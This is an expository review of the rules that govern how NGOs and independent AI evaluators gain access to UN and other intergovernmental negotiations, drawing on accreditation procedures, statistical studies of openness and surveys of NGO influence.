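# Access rights for independent evaluators and civil society in AI governance bodies

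## How outside organisations enter negotiations between states

International organisations are associations of states. Governments hold the seats and the votes because they sign the treaties and have to carry them out. Each body has rules on which outside organisations may attend its meetings, speak, submit papers or see draft texts. Those admitted are usually observers, who take part without a vote. When states settle such rules for a particular negotiation, diplomats call them modalities.

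Under the UN Charter, states and UN agencies from outside the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the 54-state body for economic and social affairs, may take part in its deliberations without a vote. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) may only be consulted. ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), usually cited as resolution 1996/31, still governs that consultation and calls the distinction deliberate and fundamental.

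Governments have practical reasons to keep outsiders out of negotiations. Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer (2013) point out in *Civil society participation in global governance* that outsiders who are admitted can leak confidential information, dissent in public or shift a country's position against its government's wishes. They give two motives for admitting outsiders anyway. Governments want expertise they lack, or they want the legitimacy of being seen to consult. They lean towards legitimacy, partly because earlier work by Böhmelt found outside groups more often on the delegations of countries with capable bureaucracies, which need the help least. If they are right, a government's decision to admit an outside group is weak evidence that it intends to use the group's expertise.

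Such rules now also decide who takes part in international discussions of artificial intelligence, but they don't fit third-party AI evaluators well. A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation, separate from both the AI developer and the government, that tests AI systems or reviews a developer's safety claims. Unlike an advocacy group, which campaigns for an outcome, an evaluator mainly offers findings, whatever its staff think about policy. AI companies have a commercial stake in the test results. Government testing institutes may run similar tests, but they belong to a state and can take part in a negotiation through its delegation.

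Of the outside groups that take part in negotiations between states, academics are the most similar to independent evaluators. Rietig (2011), in *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors*, sorted the outsiders at the UN climate talks into advocacy groups, business groups, local governments and research organisations. The delegates she interviewed valued the researchers for their neutrality. An evaluator would want to be grouped with the researchers, but its neutrality is easier to challenge because its findings concern particular companies' products and it may depend on those companies for access to them. Some evaluators are non-profits and so count as civil society, while others are firms.

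This section covers how access rules have affected the technical expertise that reaches negotiators, and how states have used those rules to exclude or include particular voices. Because AI bodies are young, most of the evidence comes from older fields such as climate, human rights and cybersecurity. The findings are relevant to what place, if any, international AI institutions should give to evaluators.

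### Standing status with ECOSOC

The most durable way for outside organisations to enter negotiations between states is consultative status, a standing accreditation that the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) grants to NGOs. More than 5,000 NGOs hold it, according to *How to apply for consultative status with ECOSOC*, a guide from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. They may attend public meetings of the Council and its subsidiary bodies as observers, and UN conferences normally accredit them.

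The status comes in three grades. General status is for large organisations active across most of the Council's work. They may propose agenda items and circulate statements of up to 2,000 words. Special status is for organisations with competence in a few fields, whose statements may run to 500 words in the Council and 1,500 in its commissions. Organisations on the Roster, the lowest grade, attend meetings in their own field and contribute when invited. These limits leave little room for a technical report. One exception that may matter to evaluators is that the word limits do not apply when a commission recommends that an organisation with special competence carry out a specific study.

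In 1996, ECOSOC said it would consult outside organisations both to secure expert information or advice from those with special competence and to let those that represent important parts of public opinion express their views. The admission criteria suit the second purpose better than the first. An applicant must work on matters within the Council's remit and share the aims of the UN Charter. It must have existed for at least two years and have a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution. Its members should control its policies through voting or some other democratic and transparent process, and most of its money should come from affiliates or members. An organisation with other funding must explain why to the satisfaction of the committee that reviews applications, and must declare any government support.

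A small non-profit that tests AI models could apply for special status, but a for-profit evaluator could not, because the status is open only to non-profits. The non-profit would register a profile online and fill in UN DESA's *Questionnaire of the Application for Consultative Status*, which begins with the organisation's aims, how it pursues them and its recent projects. It would also upload its constitution, registration certificate, latest accounts and annual report, in English or French. If it has no voting members and is funded by grants or testing fees, it would need to explain these arrangements.

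Applications are due by 1 June of the year before review. An application completed on 1 June 2027 could receive a final decision in April 2028, while one completed a day later would wait until at least April 2029. In the meantime, UN staff check that the file is complete. The Committee on NGOs, made up of 19 states that ECOSOC elects for four-year terms, judges the application on its merits. If the applicant is a national organisation, its home government may also comment, and the applicant may respond.

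*A Practical Guide to the UN Committee on NGOs* (Openshaw and Evans, 2017) describes how the Committee handles applications for consultative status. Its publisher, the International Service for Human Rights, has long campaigned for easier accreditation, but the guide draws on more than ten years of observing the Committee. Before each session, the members review new applications in a closed meeting with no official record and sort them into unpublished lists of uncontroversial and problematic cases. In the open session, the Committee spends an average of two or three minutes on each application. The chair asks whether any state wishes to speak, and if none does, the Committee recommends status. If a member asks a question, the application is put on hold until the applicant answers. Unless the applicant satisfies the Committee before the session closes, the application is held over to the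 next session.

This is deferral, which lets any member delay an application, and the resolution does not limit how often a state may use it. Questions can concern a gap in the accounts, the wording of a web page about Taiwan, or the applicant's opinions. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, applied, China asked for its view of the relationship between privacy and public security. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, a 2026 article from an alliance that advocates for civil society, describes the extreme case of a network working on caste discrimination that waited 15 years. Applicants can answer questions in person in New York but not by video link. At the January 2026 session, the Committee adjourned early without holding the question period.

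Outright refusal is rarer and usually takes a vote, which any member can call. The Committee closes the application if a motion to grant status fails, and defers it again if the vote is tied.

An applicant has the right to respond to objections before the Committee decides. The resolution requires the Committee to give written reasons when it recommends suspending or withdrawing an organisation's existing status, but not when it decides on a new application. The Committee sends questions in its own name, although anyone sitting in the open session can hear which state asked them.

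The Committee only makes recommendations to ECOSOC, so applicants can seek a second political decision but cannot appeal to an independent body. The Council almost always follows the recommendation, but a friendly government can ask it not to. In December 2022 the United States took the deferred applications of nine human rights and minority groups to the full Council, which approved them by 24 votes to 17, with 12 abstentions (Associated Press, 2022). UN-Habitat's *Recent cases on stakeholder engagement in United Nations Conferences* (2024) lists seven Council decisions between 2016 and 2023 that granted status against the Committee's recommendation. This route depends on a government being willing to put effort into the case. Without one, an applicant can try again, normally no earlier than the second year after the session that considered its file.

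### Accreditation to a single process

The 1996 resolution also lets an organisation without consultative status apply to a single conference or negotiation, under a procedure that on paper protects applicants rather well. The conference secretariat assesses each organisation's competence and the relevance of its work, then circulates the list to states, which have 14 days to comment. The applicant sees the comments and may respond. If the secretariat does not recommend an applicant, it must tell the applicant why. The states preparing the conference must decide within 24 hours of taking up the recommendations, and if they miss that deadline the applicant gets interim accreditation. The procedure is still in use: CoNGO's *Take Action* page carried a call for applications under these provisions for the UN crime congress of April 2026.

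Many processes, however, work on a non-objection basis, admitting an applicant unless a member state objects. Under the 1996 procedure, states decide on a recommendation about competence, whereas under non-objection a single government can keep an applicant out without mentioning competence. The International Service for Human Rights protested against a draft resolution that would have applied a strict version of this rule to a meeting on migration and development, allowing any state to exclude any NGO on any ground.

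A state's objection to an outside organisation does more harm if the state need not explain it and no one can overrule it. The UN working group on cybersecurity that met from 2021 to 2025 had weak rules on both points. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Open-ended Working Group* page, NGOs with consultative status only had to tell the secretariat that they wished to take part. Other organisations had to submit information on their purpose and activities, and could take part if no state objected. An objecting state had to inform the chair, but could choose whether to give its general reasons. The rules encouraged states to object "judiciously" but gave the full group no way to admit an organisation that a state had blocked.

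States chose a different procedure for the 2024 Summit of the Future. An AI-testing non-profit would have applied to the UN's NGO liaison service, which compiled a list for the President of the General Assembly. The President sent the list to member states, which had five days to object. If a state asked for the general basis of an objection, that state and the President's office would be told. The President's final list left out the organisations to which states had objected, but the Assembly received both the proposed and final names and made the final decision. One member state moved an amendment, and UN-Habitat records that the excluded organisations were reinstated.

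States still disagree over whether the General Assembly should make the final decision on which outside organisations may take part in a meeting. In May 2025 Russia proposed removing that decision from the rules for a meeting on youth policy. The United Nations' *Member States Diverge over Civil Society Participation*, a press summary of the debate, records the British delegate's complaint that non-objection without a final Assembly decision amounts to a veto. The Russian delegate replied that the Assembly would be admitting groups that had never passed the Committee on NGOs, and on better terms, because the text invited accredited NGOs to "attend" and the newcomers to "participate". Her point about the wording was fair, but her larger argument assumes that the Committee tests competence, which is hard to reconcile with the questions it asks. The Assembly rejected the amendment by 76 votes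 to 15, with 47 abstentions.

### Delegations, expert panels and submissions

The remaining routes avoid these procedures, wholly or in part. A government can put an outsider on its own delegation. Böhmelt and colleagues report that more than 70% of the 193 countries at the 2011 UN climate talks did so, and that about 18% of all delegation members came from civil society, a term they use broadly enough to include business. Delegation members can enter the unofficial sessions where governments draft text, receive state documents and put forward proposals. Foreign governments cannot object to their inclusion. However, the expert represents a country, and a government can pick people who already agree with it. This loss of independence is a serious drawback for an evaluator whose value lies in belonging to no side.

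States can also appoint individuals as experts in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a scientific panel on AI in this way, with 40 members serving three-year terms. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or affiliation. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. An employee of an evaluation organisation could sit on the panel, but the organisation would have no seat. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". There were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places, according to the Secretary-General's statement in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific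 Insight*.

Outside organisations can take part most easily through written submissions and side events, which are talks or panels held around the official programme. The same resolution set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. It drew 1,532 written submissions and 59 side events, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Attending was harder than making a submission, because non-governmental groups needed accreditation and individuals acting only for themselves could not come, according to CADE's notice *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Dialogue is also not a negotiating forum and ends in a summary by its two chairs, so contributors can shape the discussion but have no treaty wording to work on.

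### Admission, presence and timing

An organisation admitted to a negotiation may still be excluded when states write the text. Under the 1996 resolution, participation in a conference "does not entail a negotiating role", and the cybersecurity group's observers could attend formal meetings and speak in a session set aside for them. States work out much of a treaty's wording outside formal meetings, in drafting groups that are often closed to observers.

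Outside organisations face practical obstacles as well as formal ones. Devex's *At COP 26 civil society groups fear exclusion from negotiations* reported anger that only four observers from environmental groups had got into the negotiations on the first two days of the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. Campaigners told Euronews (2026) that visa refusals and hotel prices keep African and Pacific participants away from climate meetings. Nasiritousi and Linnér (2016), in *Open or closed meetings*, argue that the sensitivity of a subject does not alone explain when climate negotiators close their meetings.

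Outside experts can gain access to negotiations too late to influence them, because delegates arrive with instructions. Rietig studied the 2009 climate negotiations by interviewing 21 government delegates and attending as an NGO representative. She rated academics' influence as high while governments were setting their agendas and lower at each later stage, as national positions hardened and then merged into those of negotiating blocs. In the European Union's case, she judged that academics had no influence left by the final ministerial meeting. An Irish delegate told her that advice was most useful straight after the previous year's summit, when ministries were still working out what they wanted. These are one researcher's judgements about one round of talks. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the best time for evaluators to offer advice is early, in national capitals, where no UN accreditation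 rule applies and they need only a ministry willing to listen. Rietig found an exception for academics who had joined a delegation. Countries including Bangladesh and Gambia used them as advisers and negotiators, so they could still work on the text after their government had settled its position.

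## Statistical comparisons of access rules

The UN has the best-known rules on access for outside organisations, but other international organisations often have different ones. To find out how much the rules vary and why, Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014) built a dataset for *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*. It covers 298 bodies, such as councils, committees and secretariats, in 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. Other researchers have since used the data to test their own explanations of who gets access.

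### How the dataset measures openness

Tallberg and colleagues started from a standard list of intergovernmental organisations and found 182 that were associations of governments, controlled their own budgets and decisions, had at least three members and a permanent body, and were still active in 2010. The researchers grouped the 182 by region and field and sampled at random from each group. The final 50 range from the UN and the World Trade Organization (WTO) to the International Coffee Organization. Earlier research had concentrated on the UN, the European Union and the large economic organisations. The wider sample showed that these were unusual.

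The dataset counts both companies and non-profits as outside organisations, because international organisations rarely distinguish between them when granting access. The findings are therefore relevant to for-profit evaluators too, even though ECOSOC would refuse them access.

For each body, the researchers collected the treaties, rules of procedure and policy papers and identified every arrangement that let outsiders take part. They scored each arrangement on four dimensions.

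| Dimension | Scores | What the scores mean |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 to 4 | 1 = observing or attending briefings; 2 = separate meetings for outsiders; 3 = making statements or working on projects; 4 = voting or bringing a legal complaint |
| Range | 0 to 4 | 1 = named organisations or a very select group; 2 = those meeting criteria such as shared aims and transparent funding; 3 = those from a given sector or from member states; 4 = anyone interested |
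| Permanence | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 = occasional or by invitation; 1 = a standing right |
| Codification | 0.5, 1 or 1.5 | 0.5 = officials' decision; 1 = rules made under a treaty; 1.5 = the treaty itself |

Depth and range add up to a basic score. The other two dimensions act as weights, which lower the score of rights that are temporary or easy to withdraw:

Arrangement score = (depth + range) × permanence × codification

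A body's index is the average score of its arrangements, and a closed body scores zero.

Consultative status at ECOSOC shows how this works. Accredited NGOs may make statements (depth 3), but they must first meet ECOSOC's criteria (range 2). The right is permanent (1) and rests on a resolution rather than a treaty (1), so the arrangement scores (3 + 2) × 1 × 1 = 5. ECOSOC as a whole scored only 2.4 in 2010, because the index averages consultative status with two much weaker arrangements. Oddly, this means a body can lower its score by adding a minor route for outsiders, even though nobody loses any rights. Even so, ECOSOC scored three times the 2010 average of 0.8.

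The index is less suited to non-objection procedures. For example, a hypothetical temporary UN working group might let relevant organisations observe its meetings unless a state objects. Observing has a depth of 1, a temporary right has a permanence of 0.5, and a decision by member states has a codification of 1. Range is harder to score because the scale has no level for a veto. If a coder treats relevance as an ordinary admission criterion, range is 2 and the score is (1 + 2) × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If the coder instead treats the objection rule as a very demanding filter, range is 1 and the score is 1.0. Either way, the group would count as more open than the average body in 2010. The score would also be the same whether states objected to no applicants or to half of them.

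### Which bodies opened

Access was fairly limited until 1990 and then grew strongly. New bodies with open rules account for about a quarter of the increase over the whole period, and rule changes at existing bodies account for the rest. A body that starts out closed can therefore open later. Even so, human rights bodies were consistently among the most open, while security and finance bodies were the most closed.

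In 2010, 86 bodies still gave outsiders no formal access, including the executive board of the International Monetary Fund. Of the bodies that gave access, 71 had an arrangement open to anyone interested, and 32 offered the greatest depth of access. The most common arrangement let only a very select group of outsiders speak or work on projects. This could suit evaluators, who are few and have more to gain from presenting findings than from watching a meeting.

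Openness varied about as much within organisations as between them. For example, the human rights and elections office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has been very open since its creation in the early 1990s, but the OSCE's Forum for Security Cooperation, which dates from the same period, had only recently begun to offer limited access by 2010. Openness also varied by function as well as field. Bodies that monitor and enforce states' compliance were the most open throughout, and those that take decisions were the least open.

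### Why some bodies are more open

Tallberg and colleagues tested several explanations for these differences. Governments might admit outsiders because they need, for example, technical expertise, help with local projects or information about states that break the rules. Democracies might be more willing to admit them because they are used to dealing with independent groups at home. States concerned about their sovereignty might keep outsiders away from decisions and security matters. Lastly, governments might have come to believe that international bodies should include civil society, or have felt pressure to act as if they believed it. Most earlier research favoured this last explanation, a norm of participation.

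The researchers used a Tobit regression, a statistical model suited to data with many zeros, because closed bodies score zero on the index. It covered 6,786 observations, each of one body in one year. Each effect below is the change in the logarithm of the index when a factor rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread. The logarithm of the index has a standard deviation of 0.38.

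| Explanation | Factor | Effect, 1950–2010 | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for expertise | Technical complexity of the body's task | Not significant | Not significant before or after 1990 either |
| Demand for local help | Projects carried out on the ground | Not significant | Positive after 1990 |
| Demand for monitoring | States' incentive to break the rules | +0.10 | Significant only after 1990 |
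| Democratic membership | Members' average level of democracy | +0.15 | Significant in both periods |
| Sovereignty costs | Work on security | −0.19 | Significant in both periods |
| Sovereignty costs | Decision-making role | Not significant | Negative before 1990 |
| Norm of participation | Mentions of related phrases in books | +0.13 | Significant only after 1990; may reflect a general time trend |
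| Norm of participation | Protests against similar organisations | +0.09 | Significant before 1990 but not after |

Democratic membership had the largest positive effect. The OSCE, for example, opened its human rights meetings to NGOs in the early 1990s, after former Soviet states began to support access. Working on security had a negative effect that was larger still, and the table understates it. A body either works on security or does not, so it is more natural to compare a security body with an otherwise similar one in another field. The security body scores 0.67 lower on the logged index.

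Over the whole period, decision-making bodies gave outsiders significantly less depth of access but did not admit a significantly narrower range of organisations. States seem willing to let a fairly wide set of organisations into such bodies as long as those organisations can do little there.

There is limited evidence that a norm of participation explains the growth in access. The measure of the norm was the number of publications that used phrases such as "democratic deficit" and "global democracy". This number rose along with access after 1990, but so did many other things, and a norm spreading everywhere would not explain why bodies grew more different from one another. Large UN conferences attended by many NGOs did not lead other bodies in the same field or region to open. Protests against international organisations peaked around 2000, about a decade after access began to grow quickly,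 so they cannot have started the trend.

The result on technical complexity matters most for evaluators. Bodies with the most technical tasks were not the most open, although they would be expected to be if governments opened bodies mainly to obtain expertise. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that organisations may find this expertise internally. The International Whaling Commission, for example, has a scientific committee of member states' own experts, which reduces its need for outside scientists. The result also fits Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer's doubts about whether governments admit outsiders for their knowledge.

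There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers rated complexity on a three-step scale, using official descriptions of each body's task. This measures how difficult the task is, but not whether governments lack people who can do it. The index also combines access for all kinds of outsiders, so a body that wanted scientists but not campaigners might not stand out. McNamara, in *Who Gets In?*, argues that organisations choose outsiders for the information or political support they can offer, and that the choice depends on which skills an organisation and its members need most. Both findings could be right, because a technical task might affect which outsiders a body admits without making the body more open overall.

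### Opening a body to regain control

In the working paper *Formalizing Informality*, McWard instead explains access by power, arguing that the United States opens international organisations to NGOs when it is losing control of those organisations. NGOs can supply information about what an organisation's staff and other members are doing. They can also add voices and demands that dilute other states' influence and slow decisions, which gives the United States more chances to intervene. But NGOs are independent and may criticise American policy, so the United States has little reason to invite them while it is getting its way.

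McWard's main case is the World Bank, where American influence fell sharply in the 1970s. The United States cast its first vote against a loan in 1971, and by 1981 it had opposed 112 loans on human rights grounds without stopping any. The Bank adopted its first formal procedure for working with NGOs that same year, and in 1989 it encouraged staff to involve them more widely. In 1993 it created the Inspection Panel, an independent body to which NGOs and local people can complain about harm from Bank projects.

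The evidence that the United States drove these changes is uneven. It is strong for the Inspection Panel, because American officials threatened to withhold money from the Bank's fund for poor countries unless staff put forward a proposal. For 1989, McWard cites American laws that called for NGO participation in projects with environmental risks. The evidence is weaker for 1981. The United States approved the first procedure, but the Treasury report that McWard cites as a call for more NGO participation dates from February 1982, after the Bank had adopted the procedure. Environmental groups were also lobbying for change, and in a later dissertation McWard acknowledges the rival explanation that NGOs persuaded American officials to act.

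The World Bank case also shows how access can bring technical information to decision-makers. NGOs monitoring the Narmada dam project in India told the Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, about resettlement problems and environmental damage. Staff had been giving the directors much more favourable reports. One director said that NGOs and staff sounded "like they are talking about two different projects". The Bank then commissioned an independent review, which recommended that it step back from the project. An AI evaluator might similarly inform a government that otherwise depends on a developer's own account of its system.

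The United States backed NGO proposals on environmental assessment and the release of information, but not NGO campaigns on debt relief, which got little serious discussion at the Bank. A powerful state can therefore shape which outside concerns receive attention even when it does not choose the organisations.

McWard also tested the argument statistically with the data from Tallberg and colleagues, using only organisations with the United States as a member. McWard assumed that the United States loses control when an organisation has many members and faces competition from similar organisations, because dissatisfied members can then go elsewhere. Organisations with both features gave NGOs more access. Technical complexity was also associated with more access, although only weakly once McWard accounted for the similarity of observations from the same organisation. The working paper reports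 similar results before and after 1990, but this is hard to check because rows in the supporting table appear to be mislabelled.

*Allies of Convenience*, a doctoral dissertation (McWard, 2023), has since developed the argument further. It replaces the earlier measure of lost control with the average distance between members' votes in the UN General Assembly and those of the United States. The new test follows each organisation over time rather than simply comparing organisations that were always different. As members' votes moved away from the American position, bodies became more open. The effect was more than twice as large in bodies that carry out an organisation's work as in its decision-making bodies, where it disappeared in some of the stricter tests. McWard expected this difference because the United States already has a formal say in decision-making bodies and has more to lose from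 letting outsiders into them.

The range of access also increased. McWard takes this as evidence that the United States wanted to dilute other states' influence, reasoning that it would have pushed for a narrow set of organisations if it had wanted only friendly ones. Two other measures of how close members are to the United States, shared defence agreements and shared memberships of other organisations, gave results in line with the theory, but a measure of which treaties states had joined gave the opposite result.

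These tests show that access grew as American control weakened, but they do not identify who asked for the change. The United States has also opposed NGO access where that access would not help it, including at the UN General Assembly in the 1990s. The argument is therefore a plausible account of when a powerful state will support outsiders, with good evidence from one organisation and suggestive evidence from others.

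### Informal bodies

All of this research concerns formal organisations, but states also cooperate through informal bodies such as the G20. *Cooperation under autonomy* defines these bodies as recurrent meetings of high-level state representatives with no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. They matter here because much cooperation on AI has been informal, including the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes.

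For *Informal governance and transnational access in world politics*, Squatrito and Sommerer (2025) collected data on outsiders' access to 94 informal bodies. Some were closed, and the open ones had different access arrangements. They tested whether openness depended on the political drawbacks of involving outsiders, the resources outsiders could offer and the institutions surrounding each body. No single explanation held across the sample, and the same factor could have different effects in different groups of bodies. An evaluator therefore cannot predict whether it will get access from a body's informality alone, and patterns found in formal organisations may not apply to informal ones.

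### What written rules leave out

The index records what the rules allow, so it cannot show who was admitted. ECOSOC's range score does not reflect how its Committee on NGOs treats applicants, and would be the same whether every application took one year or 15. The dataset also excludes access that develops through custom, such as an official's regular phone calls to a trusted expert. It counts a formal right to attend in full even if nobody uses it.

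It also contains nothing about what governments learned from the outsiders they admitted. Tallberg and colleagues warn that access alone may not bring influence. An organisation could make its access rules much more open without any new technical knowledge reaching its negotiators.

The sample has gaps that matter for AI as well. It includes only organisations with at least one permanent body, which excludes stand-alone treaty conferences, and the data end in 2010, before any international body dealt with today's AI systems.

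### Predictions for AI bodies

These explanations lead to different predictions for AI. Governments that cannot test advanced models themselves may have reason to welcome organisations that can. But technical complexity did not predict openness in the main study, and governments can rely on their own experts instead, as the whaling states did. Governments also treat advanced AI as a security matter, and security bodies are among the most closed.

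How states classify an AI body could affect access more than how technical its work is. When Tallberg and colleagues compared fields, technology bodies were not significantly less open than bodies that handle many issues, while security bodies were far less open. On this evidence, evaluators would find it easier to enter a body that sets testing standards than one that discusses military uses of AI, even if both needed the same expertise.

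A need for monitoring would favour giving evaluators access. If states agreed to limit AI development, some would have an incentive to cheat, and others would want independent information about who was cheating. In the study's model for the years after 1990, working on security lowers the logged index by 0.57, while moving from the lowest to the highest score for incentives to break the rules raises it by 0.50. An AI security body that checked compliance could thus be almost as open as a body in another field with no such task. This assumes that the two effects add up, which the study did not test. States might instead be especially reluctant to let outsiders monitor technology they consider vital to their security.

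Predictions about the effect of membership also conflict. The findings on democracy suggest that a small group of democracies would be more open to evaluators than a UN body that includes every state. McWard's argument suggests that the United States would have little reason to push for outside access in a group of close allies, but more reason in a UN body whose members often vote against it, particularly if that body did not take decisions. Both effects appear in McWard's own model for such bodies, so they could partly cancel out.

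## Surveys and interviews on whether access brings influence

Some researchers have asked the people involved whether officials listen to the organisations they admit. In *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 400 NGOs about their influence on five international organisations and held 19 interviews with diplomats and secretariat officials at the UN.

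### Trading information for access

The study tests a theory from research on lobbying in American and European politics. Officials often do not know what effects a policy would have or how the people affected would react. Outside organisations may know both, because they specialise in the issue and hear from those people. In exchange for useful information, officials give these organisations the access they need to try to shape the decision.

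The theory can hold even if the organisations are not neutral. They have reason to present information in ways that help their cause, and officials know this. Officials try to screen out unreliable groups, but thorough checks take a lot of resources, so they accept some bias in return for research they do not have to pay for. An organisation can therefore be influential without leaving officials better informed.

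Tallberg and colleagues argue that international organisations may need outside information even more than national governments do, because they usually have fewer expert staff. This seems to conflict with the finding that bodies whose tasks were more technical did not have more open rules. One possible explanation is that officials seek out experts informally, without changing any rule. The access index would miss this because it covers only formal rules, while the survey asked NGOs about the access they had in practice, including informal contact.

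### How the survey worked

Between December 2011 and July 2012 the researchers approached 900 organisations involved with the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. They received 223 completed questionnaires about the UN's central bodies by telephone (a 74% response rate) and 200 about the other four online (34%). They counted business associations and research institutes as NGOs.

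Each respondent answered about the body their organisation was most involved with, and rated the organisation's impact on policy there from 1 to 10. They also said how often they gave officials policy expertise and information about stakeholders' views. The researchers combined these two answers into a scale from 0 to 6. Respondents rated their opportunities for involvement from 0 (none) to 3 (many), and reported the number of permanent staff in their organisation in one of seven bands, from two or fewer to more than 200.

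The researchers also measured three other possible sources of influence: alliances with non-profits, alliances with for-profit organisations, and efforts to mobilise public opinion. They then used linear regression to estimate how the influence rating changes with each factor while the others stay the same.

| Change in influence rating for one step up in: | UN (173 NGOs) | UNEP (55 NGOs) | Three regional bodies (57 NGOs) |
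|---|---|---|---|
| Providing information (0 to 6) | +0.38 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Access (0 to 3) | +0.52 | +1.09 | +1.28 |
| Staff size (seven bands) | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Working with for-profit organisations (0 to 3) | +0.38 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Working with non-profits (0 to 3) | Not significant | Not significant | +1.41 |
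| Mobilising public opinion (0 to 9) | Not significant | Not significant | −0.27 |

"Not significant" here means that the estimate did not pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

### Results at the UN

Of two NGOs at the UN that were alike in every other measured respect, the one that scored a step higher on providing information would typically rate its influence 0.38 points higher. The difference between providing no information and very commonly providing both kinds of information is about 2.3 points out of ten. The difference between having no opportunities for access and having many is about 1.6 points. These differences are sizeable, but the model explains only about a quarter of the variation in influence ratings.

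The information scale measures both technical expertise and knowledge of what stakeholders want. The 0.38 therefore does not show whether expertise alone was associated with influence, which an evaluator would want to know.

Staff size had no detectable effect on how organisations rated their influence. The estimate was −0.07 points per size band (margin of error roughly −0.23 to +0.09). Even at the top of that range, the largest organisations would rate their influence only about half a point higher than the smallest. This is encouraging for small evaluators, but the poorest groups may be missing from the data. About half of the organisations that did not respond to the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part, and others may never have been able to afford to work at the UN.

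NGOs that provided more information also reported more access, as the theory predicts. Tallberg and colleagues had expected information to be more influential when it came from groups with better access, but they found no sign of this in any of the five organisations.

The interviews support the theory more directly. Asked what made NGOs effective, 87% of respondents stressed expertise, information about stakeholders and informal contacts. A Swiss diplomat thought access to as many discussions between states as possible was essential. A French diplomat said a loud message was useless if it could not fit into the diplomatic process. One UN official said neither staff nor money was the issue. But there were only 19 interviews, and officials may prefer to believe they respond to good information rather than pressure.

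### Results elsewhere

At UNEP, NGOs that provided more information reported more access, and those with more access reported more influence, but information had no separate effect on influence. At the three regional bodies outside the UN, providing information was not associated with either access or influence, but access was still associated with influence. NGOs with many opportunities for access reported about 3.6 points more influence than those with none, compared with about 3.3 points at UNEP.

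Tallberg and colleagues suggest that information may have mattered less at the regional bodies because of the subjects NGOs worked on there. 36% of these NGOs worked on science and technology, compared with 61% at UNEP, and more worked on human rights and security, where states guard their control closely. If this is right, an evaluator's findings might have less influence in a body that treats AI as a security matter, even if the evaluator has access.

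These samples are small, though, and the results changed when the researchers accounted for the issues each NGO worked on. Missing answers cut the UNEP sample to 34 organisations and the regional sample to 28. Staff size and providing information then had significant positive effects at UNEP, while access was no longer significant at the regional bodies. With so many factors and so few organisations, neither set of results is reliable.

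### When NGOs had most influence

At the UN, NGOs that were active while policy was taking shape rated their influence 0.61 points higher than those that were not, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Those active when decisions were made rated it 0.68 points higher. Being active in implementation or monitoring made no significant difference.

The result for policy formulation fits Rietig's finding that academics' influence on climate negotiations was greatest early on. The result for decision-making fits less well, and it reversed at UNEP, where NGOs active in decision-making rated their influence 1.46 points lower.

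Evaluators might find it easiest to gain access at the monitoring stage, because bodies that monitor compliance have had the most open access rules. However, NGOs active in monitoring did not report more influence on policy. They may still have affected how well states complied, which the survey did not measure.

### Whether access causes influence

NGOs might misjudge or misreport their own influence. A group that depends on membership fees might exaggerate to please its members, while a business group might understate its influence to avoid provoking opponents. Tallberg and colleagues checked for both and found no significant differences between these groups and others. They also cite studies of the Danish Parliament and the US Congress in which lobbyists' own assessments agreed fairly well with other measures of influence.

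These checks make it less likely that one type of NGO distorted the results. A more basic problem is that the same person rated an organisation's access, its provision of information and its influence. An optimistic respondent might give high ratings for all three and a frustrated one low ratings, which would create a correlation even if access had no effect. The officials could have provided an independent check, but the researchers asked them about NGOs in general rather than the organisations in the survey.

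The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Officials may give access to organisations that are already influential, for instance because ministers trust them, or a good reputation could bring both access and influence. The researchers modelled information as leading to access, and access to influence, but they based that order on their theory. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show which came first. Evidence that an organisation's influence rose after a rule change gave it access would be more convincing.

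The survey also does not show what accreditation achieves, because "opportunities for involvement" covers anything from attending meetings to having a friendly contact in the secretariat. Many accredited organisations may have little influence. *Who Governs?* (Halliday, Pacewicz and Block-Lieb, 2013), a study of delegations to the UN commission that drafts international trade law, found that the inner core of lawmakers was a tiny and unrepresentative subset of the states and outside organisations involved.

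### What negotiators never hear

Surveys of participants cannot measure what negotiators failed to learn from organisations that were kept out. Suppose a draft AI treaty relies on a test that developers can easily cheat, and a state blocks the only evaluator that knows this from attending the talks. The delegates might adopt the text and later sincerely tell an interviewer that they had all the expertise they needed. The evaluator could describe what it would have told them, but could not know whether they would have believed it or changed the text.

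Of the 223 organisations surveyed at the UN, 28 had no accreditation. Some could not get it, while others preferred to work informally. This group cannot represent excluded experts, because it includes organisations that chose to work informally and because all 28 had shown enough interest in the UN to appear in a directory of international organisations.

Exclusion could also make the survey results overstate how much influence information brings. If states tend to block organisations whose information they do not want to hear, information from those that remain will be more welcome than information from the full group that wanted to take part.

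To estimate what is lost by excluding organisations, researchers could compare similar negotiations with different access rules. They could also ask independent experts to find technical mistakes in an agreed text, then check whether an excluded organisation had warned about them. Either approach would have to account for experts who reach delegates by other routes, as some did after being excluded from the UN cybersecurity talks.

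### Tracing proposals into official texts

Researchers can also study influence by comparing what outside groups proposed with what states wrote. Several have done this for the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records and recommend improvements. Outside groups cannot make official recommendations, but they can send written submissions, which the UN human rights office summarizes for each review.

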